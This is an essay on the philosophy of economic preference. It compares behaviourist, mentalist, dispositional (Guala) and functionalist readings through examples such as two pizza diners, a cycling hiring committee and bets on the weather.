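# Dispositional, functionalist and intentional-stance interpretations of economic preference

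## What economists mean by a preference, and two standard readings of it

In economics, a preference is a comparison between options, as when a shopper prefers tea to coffee or a voter prefers one candidate to another. Economists use preferences to explain and predict choices, and often to judge whether a policy serves the people it affects. They largely agree on the mathematics of preference but disagree about what it describes. Behaviourists hold that preferences are nothing more than patterns of actual or possible choice, while mentalists hold that they are real mental states that help to cause choices. The dispute is old, but Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, traces its current round to a defence of behaviourism that the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer circulated in 2005. Several philosophers have since developed positions that fit neither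 view.

### Rankings and numbers

The economist KC Border (2012) points out in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* that "I prefer to ride my motorcycle" is an unfinished thought, because it doesn't say what the alternative is. Economists therefore treat preference as a relation between two options. The basic relation is usually weak preference, which means that the agent finds x at least as good as y. If the agent also finds y at least as good as x, the agent is indifferent between them. If not, the agent strictly prefers x.

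A preference relation is a ranking built from such pairs, and economists usually assume that it is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that an agent who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z.

Suppose a café serves coffee, tea and water. Completeness requires a customer to have a view on each pair of drinks. If she ranks coffee above tea and tea above water, transitivity requires her to rank coffee above water.

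A utility function assigns numbers to the options in this ranking, with higher numbers for preferred options. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* score each option in a finite set by counting the options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. Coffee gets 3, tea 2 and water 1. But 300, 20 and −5 would work equally well, since any numbers in the same order represent the same ranking. Scores of 3 and 1 therefore don't mean that coffee is three times as good as water.

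Now suppose that the customer's ranking runs in a circle, so that she prefers water to coffee. Each drink is then at least as good as itself and one other, and the recipe gives all three a score of 2, which would make her indifferent. She isn't. Nor can any other numbers help, because coffee's number would have to be higher than tea's, tea's higher than water's, and water's higher than coffee's. On a finite set, a utility function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. (Infinite sets call for a further condition, such as continuity.)

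"She maximises utility" now means only that she takes the option she ranks highest. In the 1870s, utility meant a quantity of pleasure. Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization* how economists of the 1930s and 1940s kept the idea of maximising utility while no longer linking it to pleasure and pain.

Real people violate both completeness and transitivity. Someone offered a holiday in Cork or in Ayr might have no feeling that relates the two, which is different from being indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a well-known example of how transitivity fails, in which a thousand cups of coffee each contain one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

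The usual defence of transitivity is that rational agents ought to satisfy it, and the best-known argument for this is the money pump. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument works only if she remains willing to pay for every swap, however much she has already lost.

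### Samuelson's axiom and the behaviourist reading

We can observe what a customer orders but not how the customer ranks the options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to derive the theory of consumer demand from a restriction on choices alone, namely that a person who selects one bundle of goods over a second does not also select the second over the first. Economists now call this the weak axiom of revealed preference and usually state it for menus. If an agent chooses x from a menu that includes y, then whenever the agent chooses y from a menu that includes x, the agent also chooses x. (An agent can choose both when they are tied.) A customer who orders coffee when the café has coffee, tea and water, but tea when it has only coffee and tea, violates the axiom.

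Suppose an observer knows what the customer would choose from every possible menu drawn from a finite set of drinks. Her choices satisfy the weak axiom if and only if there is a complete and transitive ranking of the drinks such that she always chooses the highest-ranked drink on the menu. The observer can work out this ranking from her choices on the two-drink menus.

If her choices from every possible menu satisfy the weak axiom, they cannot run in a circle, with coffee chosen over tea, tea over water and water over coffee. If they did, she would still have to take something from the menu of all three. If she took coffee, she would have chosen it with water available, so her choice of water from the menu of water and coffee would break the axiom. The same would happen whichever drink she took. This argument relies on her choice from the menu of all three, but in an example of Border's the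 observer sees only the three pairs. No pair comes up twice, so nothing violates the weak axiom, and the choices still run in a circle. Economists have stronger axioms for such cases, which rule out contradictions along chains of choices.

Whether choices count as consistent also depends on how the observer describes the options. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea rather than go home. On the next visit, the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves. These choices violate the weak axiom, though few would call them unreasonable, since the visitor learned something about the friend from the second offer. An economist can restore consistency by counting "tea with a friend who offers cocaine" as a different option from plain tea. But that describes the options as the visitor sees them, which an observer can't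 learn from the visitor's movements alone.

The theorem establishes only the conditions under which choices fit a ranking, so a mentalist can accept it. It nevertheless encourages behaviourism, because if consistent choices and a ranking contain the same information, a ranking in the mind seems unnecessary. "Revealed preference" has accordingly had two meanings. In the strong sense, preferences are choices, while in the weak sense, choices are evidence of preferences, and what preferences are remains open.

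Historians dispute which version Samuelson held, but the strong version is worth examining whoever believed it. In his 1938 article, he promised to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis", and many later readers took him for a behaviourist. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, calls that image misleading because, after some contrasting attempts in 1936 and 1937, Samuelson had come to advocate purely ordinal utility theory by about the middle of 1938. Others have suggested that he changed his mind before 1950, but Moscati thinks either that he did not or that the question is badly posed. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, adds that revealed preference was a broad programme with sharply different versions, never a single theory.

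### Hausman's alternative

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends the mentalist reading. He starts more from what economists do with preferences than from what they say about them. He argues that their practice relies on three assumptions besides completeness and transitivity: that preferences do not change with the context or the other options on offer, that they stay largely stable over the period the economist wants to explain, and that they determine choice, so that an agent who knows which options are feasible never chooses one while preferring another. Hausman does not think that people meet all of these conditions, and he accepts that an incomplete preference is still a preference. But he holds that preferences must be the sort of thing of which these assumptions could be true, and he concludes that they are total subjective comparative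 evaluations.

"Comparative" means that a preference ranks one option against another, whereas a person can want both coffee and tea without ranking them. Hausman uses "evaluation" to mean only a ranking that influences choice, whatever its source and however irrational. "Subjective" means that the agent ranks the options as she understands them, so her ranking depends on what she believes about their properties and consequences.

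"Total" departs furthest from ordinary speech. Someone might say she would prefer to stay at home but has promised to go out. In Hausman's sense, the promise counts towards her preference, and if she goes out freely, knowing she could stay, she does not prefer to stay. Apart from her beliefs and constraints, everything that influences her choice does so through her preference. A ranking based only on her own enjoyment, or only on the benefit to her uncle, would be partial. A total ranking need not be careful, and may rest partly on a whim.

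Erik Angner, another philosopher of economics, objects that this makes preferences far too intellectual. An agent would have to weigh countless considerations to rank everything in light of everything relevant, and economists show little sign of believing that anyone does this. Moscati agrees, and finds economists' practice closer to treating preferences as simple, unreflective desires. Hausman replies that he never offered a theory of how people form preferences. Nobody could do the weighing that a complete ranking requires, which is why completeness and transitivity are idealisations.

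The reply works, but if an evaluation is just a ranking that influences choice, calling preferences evaluations gives no reason to place them in a mind. The case for placing them there then rests mostly on the word "subjective", and so on the part that belief plays in choice.

### Two diners at the same restaurant

Francesco Guala's *Preferences* (2019) uses an example to show that people with opposite preferences can make the same choice if their beliefs differ. Tony prefers the restaurant Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he goes to Bella Napoli because he believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent believes that both are open and goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it.

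Watching Tony on more evenings like this one would not help an observer who ignores his beliefs. Tony thinks Vesuvio is closed, so his choice of Bella Napoli is not evidence that he prefers it. His belief is no easier to infer from his behaviour. An observer who already knew that Tony prefers Vesuvio could infer from his walk to Bella Napoli that he thinks Vesuvio is closed, but without that knowledge, the walk fits many combinations of preference and belief. Inferring either one requires a premise about the other, and Guala, following earlier critics such as Hausman, regards this as a circle that the behaviourist cannot satisfactorily escape.

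Guala's second case extends the problem to choices that depend on other people. Neither Tony nor Vincent gives money for the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony would be sorry to lose the fair but expects nobody else to contribute. Vincent hates Christmas fairs and would give nothing even if everyone else contributed. An economist cannot tell from their behaviour alone what kind of strategic situation either man is in.

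Hausman has a related objection that does not involve mistaken beliefs. In a game, a player's best move depends on how she ranks outcomes that only her opponent can bring about. Voters rank the possible winners of an election, though no single voter chooses the winner. If preferences were just the agent's own choices, people would have no preferences over such outcomes, and game theory would lack the rankings it needs.

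One behaviourist reply is to add the agent's beliefs to the description of the situation or, as the philosopher Johanna Thoma proposes, to describe the options as the agent believes them to be. Guala finds adding beliefs perfectly sensible, but it brings back the psychology that behaviourists wanted to remove. Another reply is to appeal to hypothetical choice. For example, Tony prefers Vesuvio because he would go there if he believed it was open. Hausman answers that a disposition to choose, conditional on a belief, simply is a mentalist preference.

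That last step is the weak one. The diners example does refute the claim that preferences are people's observed choices, at least where beliefs can differ. (Samuelson's theory assumed that consumers know what is on offer, so the example does not apply to it.) But the example shows only that a choice depends on a preference and a belief together. It does not show that either has to be a state of a human mind, or what else it might be.

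### Positions in between

Guala accepts that Tony has a disposition that depends on his beliefs, but denies that such a disposition must be mental. A disposition is a system's property of doing B in circumstances C, as salt dissolves in water. Its causal basis is whatever makes the system behave that way, which can be psychological in an individual diner and something quite different in a committee.

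Functionalists, among them Franz Dietrich and Christian List, hold that a state is a preference because of its functional role, which is its pattern of causes and effects, including its relations to other states such as beliefs. They count preferences as mental states, but in a sense of "mental" that does not require a human brain.

Don Ross builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. An observer takes this stance when they predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For Ross, preferences are real when attributing them captures a pattern in behaviour that we would otherwise miss in explaining and predicting it.

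The choice among these views affects what an economist should accept as evidence. A strict behaviourist needs only people's choices. A mentalist can also count what people say about their preferences, because they are reporting on their own minds. Guala thinks an economist can ascribe a preference without knowing its causal basis, though knowing it usually helps to describe the preference accurately. Ross asks whether ascribing the preference helps to explain and predict behaviour in ways that a simpler description would not.

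The choice between these readings also affects who or what can have preferences. Mentalists have tended to attribute preferences only to humans and perhaps the higher animals. On their view, machines, plants and institutions merely behave in ways that an observer can interpret as choice. Hausman has since found Guala's case that committees, other animals and robots can have preferences compelling, and he now describes the mentalist view as a view of human preferences only.

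## A pizza diner and a hiring committee: preferences as dispositions with different causes

Guala bases his account of preference on a definition of "disposition" that applies to salt as well as people. A system has a disposition if it has causal properties that make it do B when circumstances C occur. He stipulates this meaning and does not try to settle what people ordinarily mean by the word, which philosophers have long disputed. He also sets aside some complications. For example, petrol is flammable because it burns at high temperatures, but it burns only where there is oxygen, and even then perhaps only with high probability.

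An explanation that cites a disposition leaves out how C leads to B. Guala puts this in a formula:

C [+ causal basis] → B

The square brackets mark the missing part. If C is putting salt in water and B is the salt dissolving, chemists can fill the brackets by describing how sodium chloride separates into ions. But cooks knew that salt was soluble long before anyone could describe this process. Likewise, someone told that a vase is fragile knows to handle it with care, without knowing how cracks spread through it.

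### Why belief belongs among the circumstances

Tony, the diner, prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli. B is the act of going to Vesuvio. C includes the prices at both restaurants, since Tony would change his habits if Vesuvio charged five dollars more for his favourite pizza. C must also include his belief that Vesuvio is open, because he went to Bella Napoli on the night he thought Vesuvio was closed.

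Including belief separates Guala from the behaviourists, who have traditionally liked dispositions. The causal basis of behaviour lies partly inside the agent, and behaviourists thought they could not know anything about it. An observer can use the formula and ignore the causal basis if B and C refer only to things the observer can see, but not if C contains a belief. Guala therefore calls preferences "belief-dependent dispositions", a phrase he takes from Hausman.

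It is better to count Tony's beliefs among the circumstances than to put them inside the brackets, as part of what makes him the kind of diner he is. Guala comes close to putting them inside when he describes the system as an agent with certain preferences and beliefs. But then the basis of Tony's preference would change whenever he changed his mind about the opening hours. Throughout the evening he spent at Bella Napoli, Tony preferred Vesuvio and would have gone there if someone had told him it was open.

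### Three refusals of pepperoni pizza

Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza, and he has since refused it three times. The first time, he recalled the food poisoning and refused because of a gut feeling. The second time, he had no gut reaction, but he remembered being ill and decided against it. By the third time, he avoided pepperoni out of habit, without thinking.

The behaviour was the same on each occasion, but its causal basis differed. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and Guala thinks it correct to generalise across the three cases and say that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza. Economists have a practical reason to generalise, because they usually want to explain what large numbers of people do, and describing every diner's decision process would be impossibly complicated.

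The generalisation has limits, though. Suppose Tony learns that the restaurant has changed its supplier. The news might persuade him to order pepperoni again if he chooses by deliberating, but it might have no effect if he chooses by gut feeling or habit. The three mechanisms lead to the same choice only in some circumstances, and an economist who wants to predict choices in other circumstances needs to know which mechanism is producing them.

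A mentalist can accept all of this, because gut feelings, decisions and habits are all psychological. To argue against mentalism, Guala needs an example of a preference whose cause is not psychological.

### The car buyer and the committee

He gives two cases with the same structure. In one, a buyer chooses between three cars, X, Y and Z, which rank as follows.

| Attribute | Best | Second | Worst |
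|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

No car is best on everything, so a careful buyer would have to decide how much speed or money to give up for comfort. Because this is hard, people comparing two options at a time tend to take a shortcut and choose whichever wins on more attributes. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. A buyer who takes this shortcut prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is a cycle.

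In the other case, a university committee has to fill an academic post. Its three members rank the candidates as follows.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| Member 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| Member 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

The university's rules require the committee to compare candidates in pairs by majority vote. Smith beats Jones by two votes to one, Jones beats Brown by two to one, and Brown beats Smith by two to one. These results match the buyer's table, with Smith in place of X, Jones in place of Y and Brown in place of Z.

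Because of the cycle, whoever sits out the first vote gets the job. If the committee begins with Smith and Jones, Smith wins and then loses to Brown. If it begins with Jones and Brown, Jones wins and then loses to Smith. Similarly, the buyer will buy whichever car she leaves until last.

But the remedies differ. The buyer's cycle comes from a short cut that saves mental effort, so an adviser could help her weigh the attributes and give each car a single score. The committee members have taken no short cut. Each has a transitive ranking, and Guala argues that presenting the candidates differently would not restore transitivity. The university would have to change the rules. It could give three points for first place, two for second and one for third. That would remove the cycle, but with these rankings each candidate would get six points, so the university would still need a way to break the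 tie.

Guala slightly overstates the contrast. If Member 3 came to rank Smith above Brown, Smith would beat both rivals and there would be no cycle, even under the old rules, so the members' evaluations do matter. Guala grants in a footnote that these evaluations are part of the causal chain, but says that an explanation of the intransitivity must also rely heavily on the rules. That seems right, since the same three rankings produce a cycle under pairwise voting and a tie under a points system.

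Guala points out that economists routinely apply choice theory to units other than individuals, with households as the standard example. Guala offers this as a reply to mentalists, who might say that a committee has preferences only as a figure of speech. In one such household, Vince prefers the mountains and Margie the sea, so the family's rule is to spend half of each holiday in each place. An economist would treat mountain and seaside resorts as perfect complements for this family, although neither Vince nor Margie sees them that way.

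Guala concludes that mentalism fails as a general account of preference. The causal basis of preference is psychological in Tony, institutional in the committee and mechanical in a robot, and Guala expects a different science to explain each. He compares preference to force in physics, an abstract concept that covers both gravity and electromagnetism. Functionalists accept the same cases but see no reason to restrict the word "mental" to human psychology. Guala's argument takes economists' practice as the guide to what preferences are, so it is strongest against a mentalist like Hausman, who also starts from that practice. Someone with independent reasons for thinking that only minds have preferences could still say that economists use the word loosely.

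### What prospect theory explains

When the agent is a person, Guala wants psychologists to fill in the brackets. His example is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain a large body of experiments on decision-making. In this theory, people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often their current situation. A salary of £40,000 is a gain for someone earning £35,000 and a loss for someone earning £45,000. Losses also count for more than gains of the same size, so the curve relating money to value is steeper below the reference point than above it.

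This curve helps to explain choices, such as why someone might turn down a bet with even odds of winning or losing £5,000. Kahneman and Tversky explain the curve's shape by saying that people begin by simplifying the options in an "editing phase", including by coding outcomes as gains or losses and by cancelling or combining parts of the options. A psychological process therefore explains the preference, which in turn explains the behaviour. Guala regards explaining behaviour as the task of choice theory and explaining human preferences as the task of psychology.

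Others have asked why people would have such mechanisms. One suggestion is that for a creature always close to extinction, avoiding a fatal loss made more sense than seeking an uncertain gain. Guala considers such explanations more remote from the decision, because they give reasons to believe that the mechanisms exist without showing how they lead to a decision.

On his reading, prospect theory changed economists' view of what human preferences are like but not the concept of preference itself. Kahneman and Tversky wrote of a "value function" rather than a utility function, but they presented it in much the same format and even included a representation theorem. Their theory does not imply that every agent with such a value function arrives at it by editing. A company, for example, might weigh losses heavily because its lenders insist on it.

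Psychological vocabulary does not guarantee a psychological explanation either. "Loss aversion" describes the shape of the curve without explaining what produces it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer complained in 1991 that several explanations in this tradition did little more than redescribe the phenomena.

### Single-track and multi-track dispositions

Tony's preference for Vesuvio is more complicated than Guala's formula suggests. The formula has one C and one B, which makes a preference look as simple as solubility. Tony's preference leads him to go to Vesuvio if he thinks it is open, to pay a little extra if the price rises, and to eat elsewhere if the price rises too far. It might also lead him to phone if he is unsure about the opening hours.

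In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle calls a disposition "single-track" if it shows itself in nearly the same way every time. For example, brittle glass shatters when something strikes it, and a habitual pipe smoker fills, lights and draws on a pipe. Most of the human dispositions that interested Ryle show themselves in many ways. To convey the heroine's pride in *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to show how the heroine acted, spoke, thought and felt in many situations, because there was no one thing she always did. Inanimate things can have dispositions like this too. A hard object resists pressure, makes a sharp sound when someone strikes it, and hurts anyone who walks into it.

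Philosophers now call these multi-track dispositions and usually credit Ryle with the idea. But when Ryle draws the contrast, he names only the single-track kind and describes the exercises of the others as "indefinitely heterogeneous". Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, writes of "what Ryle would call a multi-track behavioral disposition". His example is a bank balance. Having money in an account means that the bank will honour payments up to a certain amount, release cash from its machines and charge for an overdraft. A customer can know all this without knowing how the bank's systems work.

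Guala does not use the term "multi-track", but it suits his account, because a preference supports many if-then statements at once. Tony's preference for Vesuvio is multi-track because it is one disposition that produces several kinds of behaviour. This is easy to confuse with multiple realisability, where one kind of behaviour has several causes, as Tony's refusals of pepperoni do.

The label also affects what counts as good evidence. Ryle describes a skater who insists that the ice will bear but keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle. The skater's words are weak evidence of what he believes compared with everything else he does. If preferences are multi-track, one choice from one menu is similarly weak evidence of a preference, and an observer learns more by varying the prices, the other options and what the agent believes.

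### Feelings and thoughts as well as choices

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a broader dispositional account. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) applies it to attitudes of every sort, from believing something to hating jazz, and *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) extends the discussion of desire. His example is a father who wants his daughter to do well in school. The father tends to encourage her and to leave her in peace to do her homework. He tends to feel pleased when she succeeds and anxious when she seems to be slacking. He also tends to think in certain ways, such as making plans for her education and rejecting desires that conflict with it.

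For Schwitzgebel, having the desire is nothing more than having enough of these dispositions, other things being equal. He agrees with Guala that the causal basis does not decide the matter. Space aliens with a completely different cognitive architecture would have the desire if they matched the profile closely enough. But Guala's dispositions concern choice, whereas Schwitzgebel gives feelings and thoughts equal standing. (Ryle's examples often included daydreams and feelings too, though Schwitzgebel thinks that he played down their importance.)

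On a dispositional account, a desire can be neither clearly present nor clearly absent. Schwitzgebel considers a dieter who is tempted by a chocolate cake, tells himself that he shouldn't eat it, and looks away. Schwitzgebel suggests that we can say the dieter has some of the dispositions of a person who wants the cake and some of a person who doesn't, without having to attribute two conflicting desires to him. An economist who follows Hausman's usage would wait to see whether the dieter eats the cake, and would count everything that inclined him either way as part of one total ranking.

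The broader account also makes it harder for a committee to count as having a preference. Schwitzgebel requires only a close enough match to his list of dispositions, so he need not exclude committees altogether. But if Smith turns the job down, the committee feels no disappointment beyond that of its members, so it lacks a whole class of those dispositions. Guala's narrower account is enough for predicting what an agent will buy or whom it will appoint, but the feelings may matter a good deal for judging whether someone is better off with what they chose.

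### Is this as empty as opium's power to cause sleep?

In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium sends people to sleep because it has a *virtus dormitiva*, a power to cause sleep. If a preference is a disposition to choose, then saying that Tony chose Vesuvio because he preferred it can sound just as foolish. Guala concedes that citing a disposition doesn't help someone who wants to know how the causal process works.

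Ryle points out in *The Concept of Mind* that "the glass broke because a stone hit it" and "the glass broke when the stone hit it, because it was brittle" are different types of explanation. The second is useful to someone who wonders why the glass broke when the same stone would have bounced off a door. Similarly, if we learn that Tony has a preference against pepperoni, we can infer that his latest refusal was no accident and that he will probably refuse it at other restaurants.

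A claim about preference is false if the agent would do the same thing whatever it cost. Guala imagines that Vince has a cocaine habit that does not respond to cost at all, and says that such a habit falls outside choice theory, though he adds that even addicts are rarely so inflexible.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that preferences explain more when they cover many choices. Suppose an economist observes a woman only on days when she has no important meeting, and she always chooses coffee over tea. "She always prefers coffee" accurately summarizes those choices, but it is wrong about what produces them if she would drink tea before a meeting to keep calm. The claim about what produces her choices therefore rules out some decision mechanisms without specifying the details of the others. Beck uses this argument to defend preferences as functional states,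 and accepts that such explanations look shallow when they concern one choice by one person. The argument works equally well for dispositions with a causal basis.

A behaviourist might try to avoid the charge of emptiness without mentioning causes. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) considers the objections that revealed preferences explain choices in terms of those same choices and that they give no causal explanation. Vredenburgh replies that both objections assume a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. They should hold instead that a theory explains by bringing many facts under a few patterns. If that is right, even a purely behavioural account can be informative, and the remaining disagreement between Guala and the behaviourist is about whether preferences help to cause choices.

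Guala was less confident about this in *Are preferences for real?* (2011), which suggested that behaviourism might be the only defensible reading of rational choice theory that avoids explicit reference to unobservable entities. That reading denies preferences any causal role in explaining action and cuts choice theory off from psychology. His 2019 account avoids both consequences by including unobservable beliefs in C and treating preferences as causally effective.

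The opium objection does succeed when an economist invents a preference to match a single choice and expects nothing further to follow from it. The explanation is then as empty as the doctor's.

### Can Thoma do without the causal basis?

Thoma (2020) thinks that economists can take account of beliefs and still treat preferences as choices. *In defence of revealed preference theory* accepts a "limited mentalism", which applies only to how the options are described. According to Beck, Thoma sets two conditions on this description. It must be consistent with what the agent believes about the options, provided those beliefs are consistent with one another. It must also include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the agent's choice. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An economist should not infer that she likes wasabi by the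 spoonful, because the option as Sam saw it was avocado cream.

Thoma's reason for stopping there resembles Guala's for his brackets. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) points out that people choose out of habit, impulse, obligation or careful calculation, and that decision theory also fits the behaviour of rats and pigeons. She would rather leave the causes of choice unspecified. She also doubts that people have the mental preferences the theory would require, because few people have attitudes to such specific options. To make a person's choices look consistent, an economist may have to describe an option as "coffee in the morning, on a day when I am not running late, when there is enough left for my flatmate".

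Hausman replies that people's choices are no more specific than their attitudes. An observer who sees someone drink coffee one day will be surprised when the same person drinks tea the next because of a sore throat. He also points out that, on Thoma's description, Vincent chose to eat at Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Vesuvio, while Tony chose to eat there when he could not. The two diners therefore made different choices, but nobody could tell this from watching them. Asking Tony would not settle the matter by itself, because believing him when he says that Vesuvio is closed means assuming that he wants to tell the truth.

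Thoma already grants that her theory isn't behaviourist about beliefs. Whether preferences can remain purely behavioural is a harder question. Beck argues that Thoma's second condition prevents this, because the obvious reason a feature would change someone's choice is that their preferences are sensitive to it, so the economist has to use information about motivation. This objection is weaker than it looks, since Thoma could answer that economists can discover which features matter by observing when choices change, without explaining why.

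Hausman has a better argument. Suppose he has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferences were actual choices, preferring toast might mean having chosen it over bran flakes, and then he would have no preference. Or it might mean never having chosen bran flakes when toast was available, and then he would prefer toast to bran flakes but also, by the same test, bran flakes to toast. Thoma's definition can avoid this because it allows her to refer to what he would choose. But a claim about what he would choose is only a prediction, and to make that prediction the economist has to ascribe to him a present disposition to choose toast if he believed he had the choice.

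Redescribing the options therefore leads to something very close to Guala's belief-dependent dispositions, so it does not save a purely behavioural reading. Thoma and Guala still disagree about whether a preference includes the causes of choice. Thoma holds that a preference is nothing more than what the agent does or would choose, whereas Guala's definition requires the agent to have causal properties that produce the choice. Guala's version better explains why we should trust predictions about choices that nobody has yet faced.

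Hausman calls such a disposition a mentalist preference, yet he accepts that committees, other animals and robots can also have belief-dependent dispositions. He can hold both views only if a disposition's conditional form does not make it mental. In Tony's case, both the belief and the causes of his choice are states of his mind.

The beliefs we attribute to a hiring committee may be information in its file rather than states of anyone's mind. Guala suggests that the committee's information consists of CVs, letters and interviews, and that institutional rules can determine which of it counts. Suppose all three members have heard that Brown is about to take a job elsewhere, but the rules forbid them to consider hearsay. They will then vote as though Brown were available, which none of them believes, because the committee's choice depends on what is in the file.

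## A bet on the weather: preferences as states defined by their role in decision theory

The hiring committee's file plays much the same role for the committee as Tony's belief about opening hours plays for Tony. New information changes it, and it affects what the committee chooses. For functionalists, a state is a belief because it plays this role, and a preference because it moves an agent towards some outcomes rather than others. To turn this into a definition, they have to describe both roles without using the words "belief" and "preference". That looks hard because, as with the two diners, beliefs and preferences affect choice only in combination.

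### How a theory can define its own terms

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who also wrote on economics, worked out the basic technique in 1929. The American philosopher David Lewis turned it into a method of definition around 1970. He compared it to a detective story in which the detective announces that X, Y and Z committed the murder together. The detective says that X was once the victim's business partner, that Y and Z met in a bar last week, and so on. He never defines the letters, but the listeners learn what someone must have done to be X. If exactly one trio fits the story, the letters name those three people.

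A very small decision theory can play the part of the detective's story:

1. Evidence that something will happen raises an agent's belief that it will.
2. Enjoying an outcome raises an agent's preference for it.
3. An agent chooses the option with the highest score. To get an option's score, multiply the agent's preference for each possible outcome by the agent's belief that the option will lead to it, and add up the results.
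4. When someone asks, an agent with no reason to mislead reports these beliefs and preferences.

Here, "belief" means a number from 0 to 1, like a probability, and "preference" means a utility. Economists call the score in sentence 3 expected utility. In the café example, the utility numbers showed only the order of the drinks, but now the gaps between the numbers matter too, because they affect the scores.

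The next step is to replace the two words with letters. There are two quantities, X and Y, such that evidence that something will happen raises its X, enjoying an outcome raises its Y, the agent chooses the option with the highest total of Y times X, and the agent reports X and Y when asked. Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence. It doesn't mention belief or preference, and every word in it had a meaning before anyone stated the theory.

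Lewis then defined belief as whatever fills the place of X and preference as whatever fills the place of Y, provided that exactly one pair of things fits, or comes close enough. If T(belief, preference) is short for the four sentences, the Ramsey sentence is "there are an x and a y such that T(x, y)", and Lewis's definition is "belief and preference are the only x and y such that T(x, y)".

Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, gives a fuller example. An imaginary listener, Eve, has a utility of 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for a Beyoncé song, and thinks there is a 25% chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. Clarke describes how these three quantities would affect her choices and emotions, and how information and the company she keeps would affect the quantities. Once these causes and effects have been described, the labels "utility"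 and "probability" can be dropped, because they add nothing to the description. Most philosophers would require only that the states tend to have these effects, since a surprised person, for example, does not always raise her eyebrows.

This method avoids the behaviourist's circularity in one respect, because it defines "belief" and "preference" together, so neither definition depends on the other. But an observer who sees only choices still has to work out how much of each choice is due to belief and how much to preference.

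### Two explanations of one indifference

Suppose Joan has to choose between two vouchers. The rain voucher gives her a free taxi ride tomorrow only if it rains, and the dry voucher gives her the same ride only if it is dry. She is indifferent between them.

Perhaps Joan thinks the probability of rain is 1/2 and values the ride equally in either weather. Or perhaps she thinks the probability of rain is only 1/3 but values the ride twice as much in the rain. Suppose a ride on a dry day is worth 6 to her and getting nothing is worth 0. On the first explanation, each voucher has an expected value of 1/2 × 6 = 3. On the second, the rain voucher has an expected value of 1/3 × 12 = 4, and the dry voucher has an expected value of 2/3 × 6 = 4. Joan is indifferent between the vouchers on both explanations.

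The obvious remedy is to offer her more bets. Suppose a free lunch on a dry day is worth 12 to her and, on the one-third explanation, rain doubles the value of every prize, including lunches.

| Bet | Score if rain has probability 1/2 and prizes keep their value | Score if rain has probability 1/3 and doubles the value of prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Ride if it rains | 3 | 4 |
| Ride if it is dry | 3 | 4 |
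| Ride in either weather | 6 | 8 |
| Lunch if it rains | 6 | 8 |
| Lunch if it rains, ride if it is dry | 9 | 12 |

Each score on the right is 4/3 of the score beside it, so both explanations rank the bets in the same order. The same is true of any other bet on rain and dry weather. Suppose that, on the even-chance explanation, a bet's prize is worth *a* to Joan if it rains and *b* if it is dry. The bet then scores ½*a* + ½*b* on that explanation and ⅓ × 2*a* + ⅔ × *b* on the one-third explanation, which is ⅔*a* + ⅔*b*, again 4/3 as much. A 9/10 probability of rain also fits all of Joan's bets equally well if every prize is worth nine times as much to her in dry weather.

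Economists who follow Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derive a single probability from such bets by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. On this assumption, Joan's probability is 1/2. But none of her bets on the weather can show that the assumption is true of her.

### What could break the tie

Choices leave some questions open that aren't worth settling. The factor of 4/3 is only a difference of scale, like that between metres and feet. But someone who gives rain a probability of 1/2 disagrees about the weather with someone who gives it 1/3.

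Dietrich and List (2016) discuss a similar problem in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, using an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when only the medium and small ones are left. No ranking of apples fits both choices. The guest might be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on a complicated ranking of apples-in-situations. All three explanations fit the choices, but Dietrich and List point out that they may lead us to expect different reports from the guest and different choices in new situations. They recommend looking for such evidence before concluding that there is no fact about which explanation is correct.

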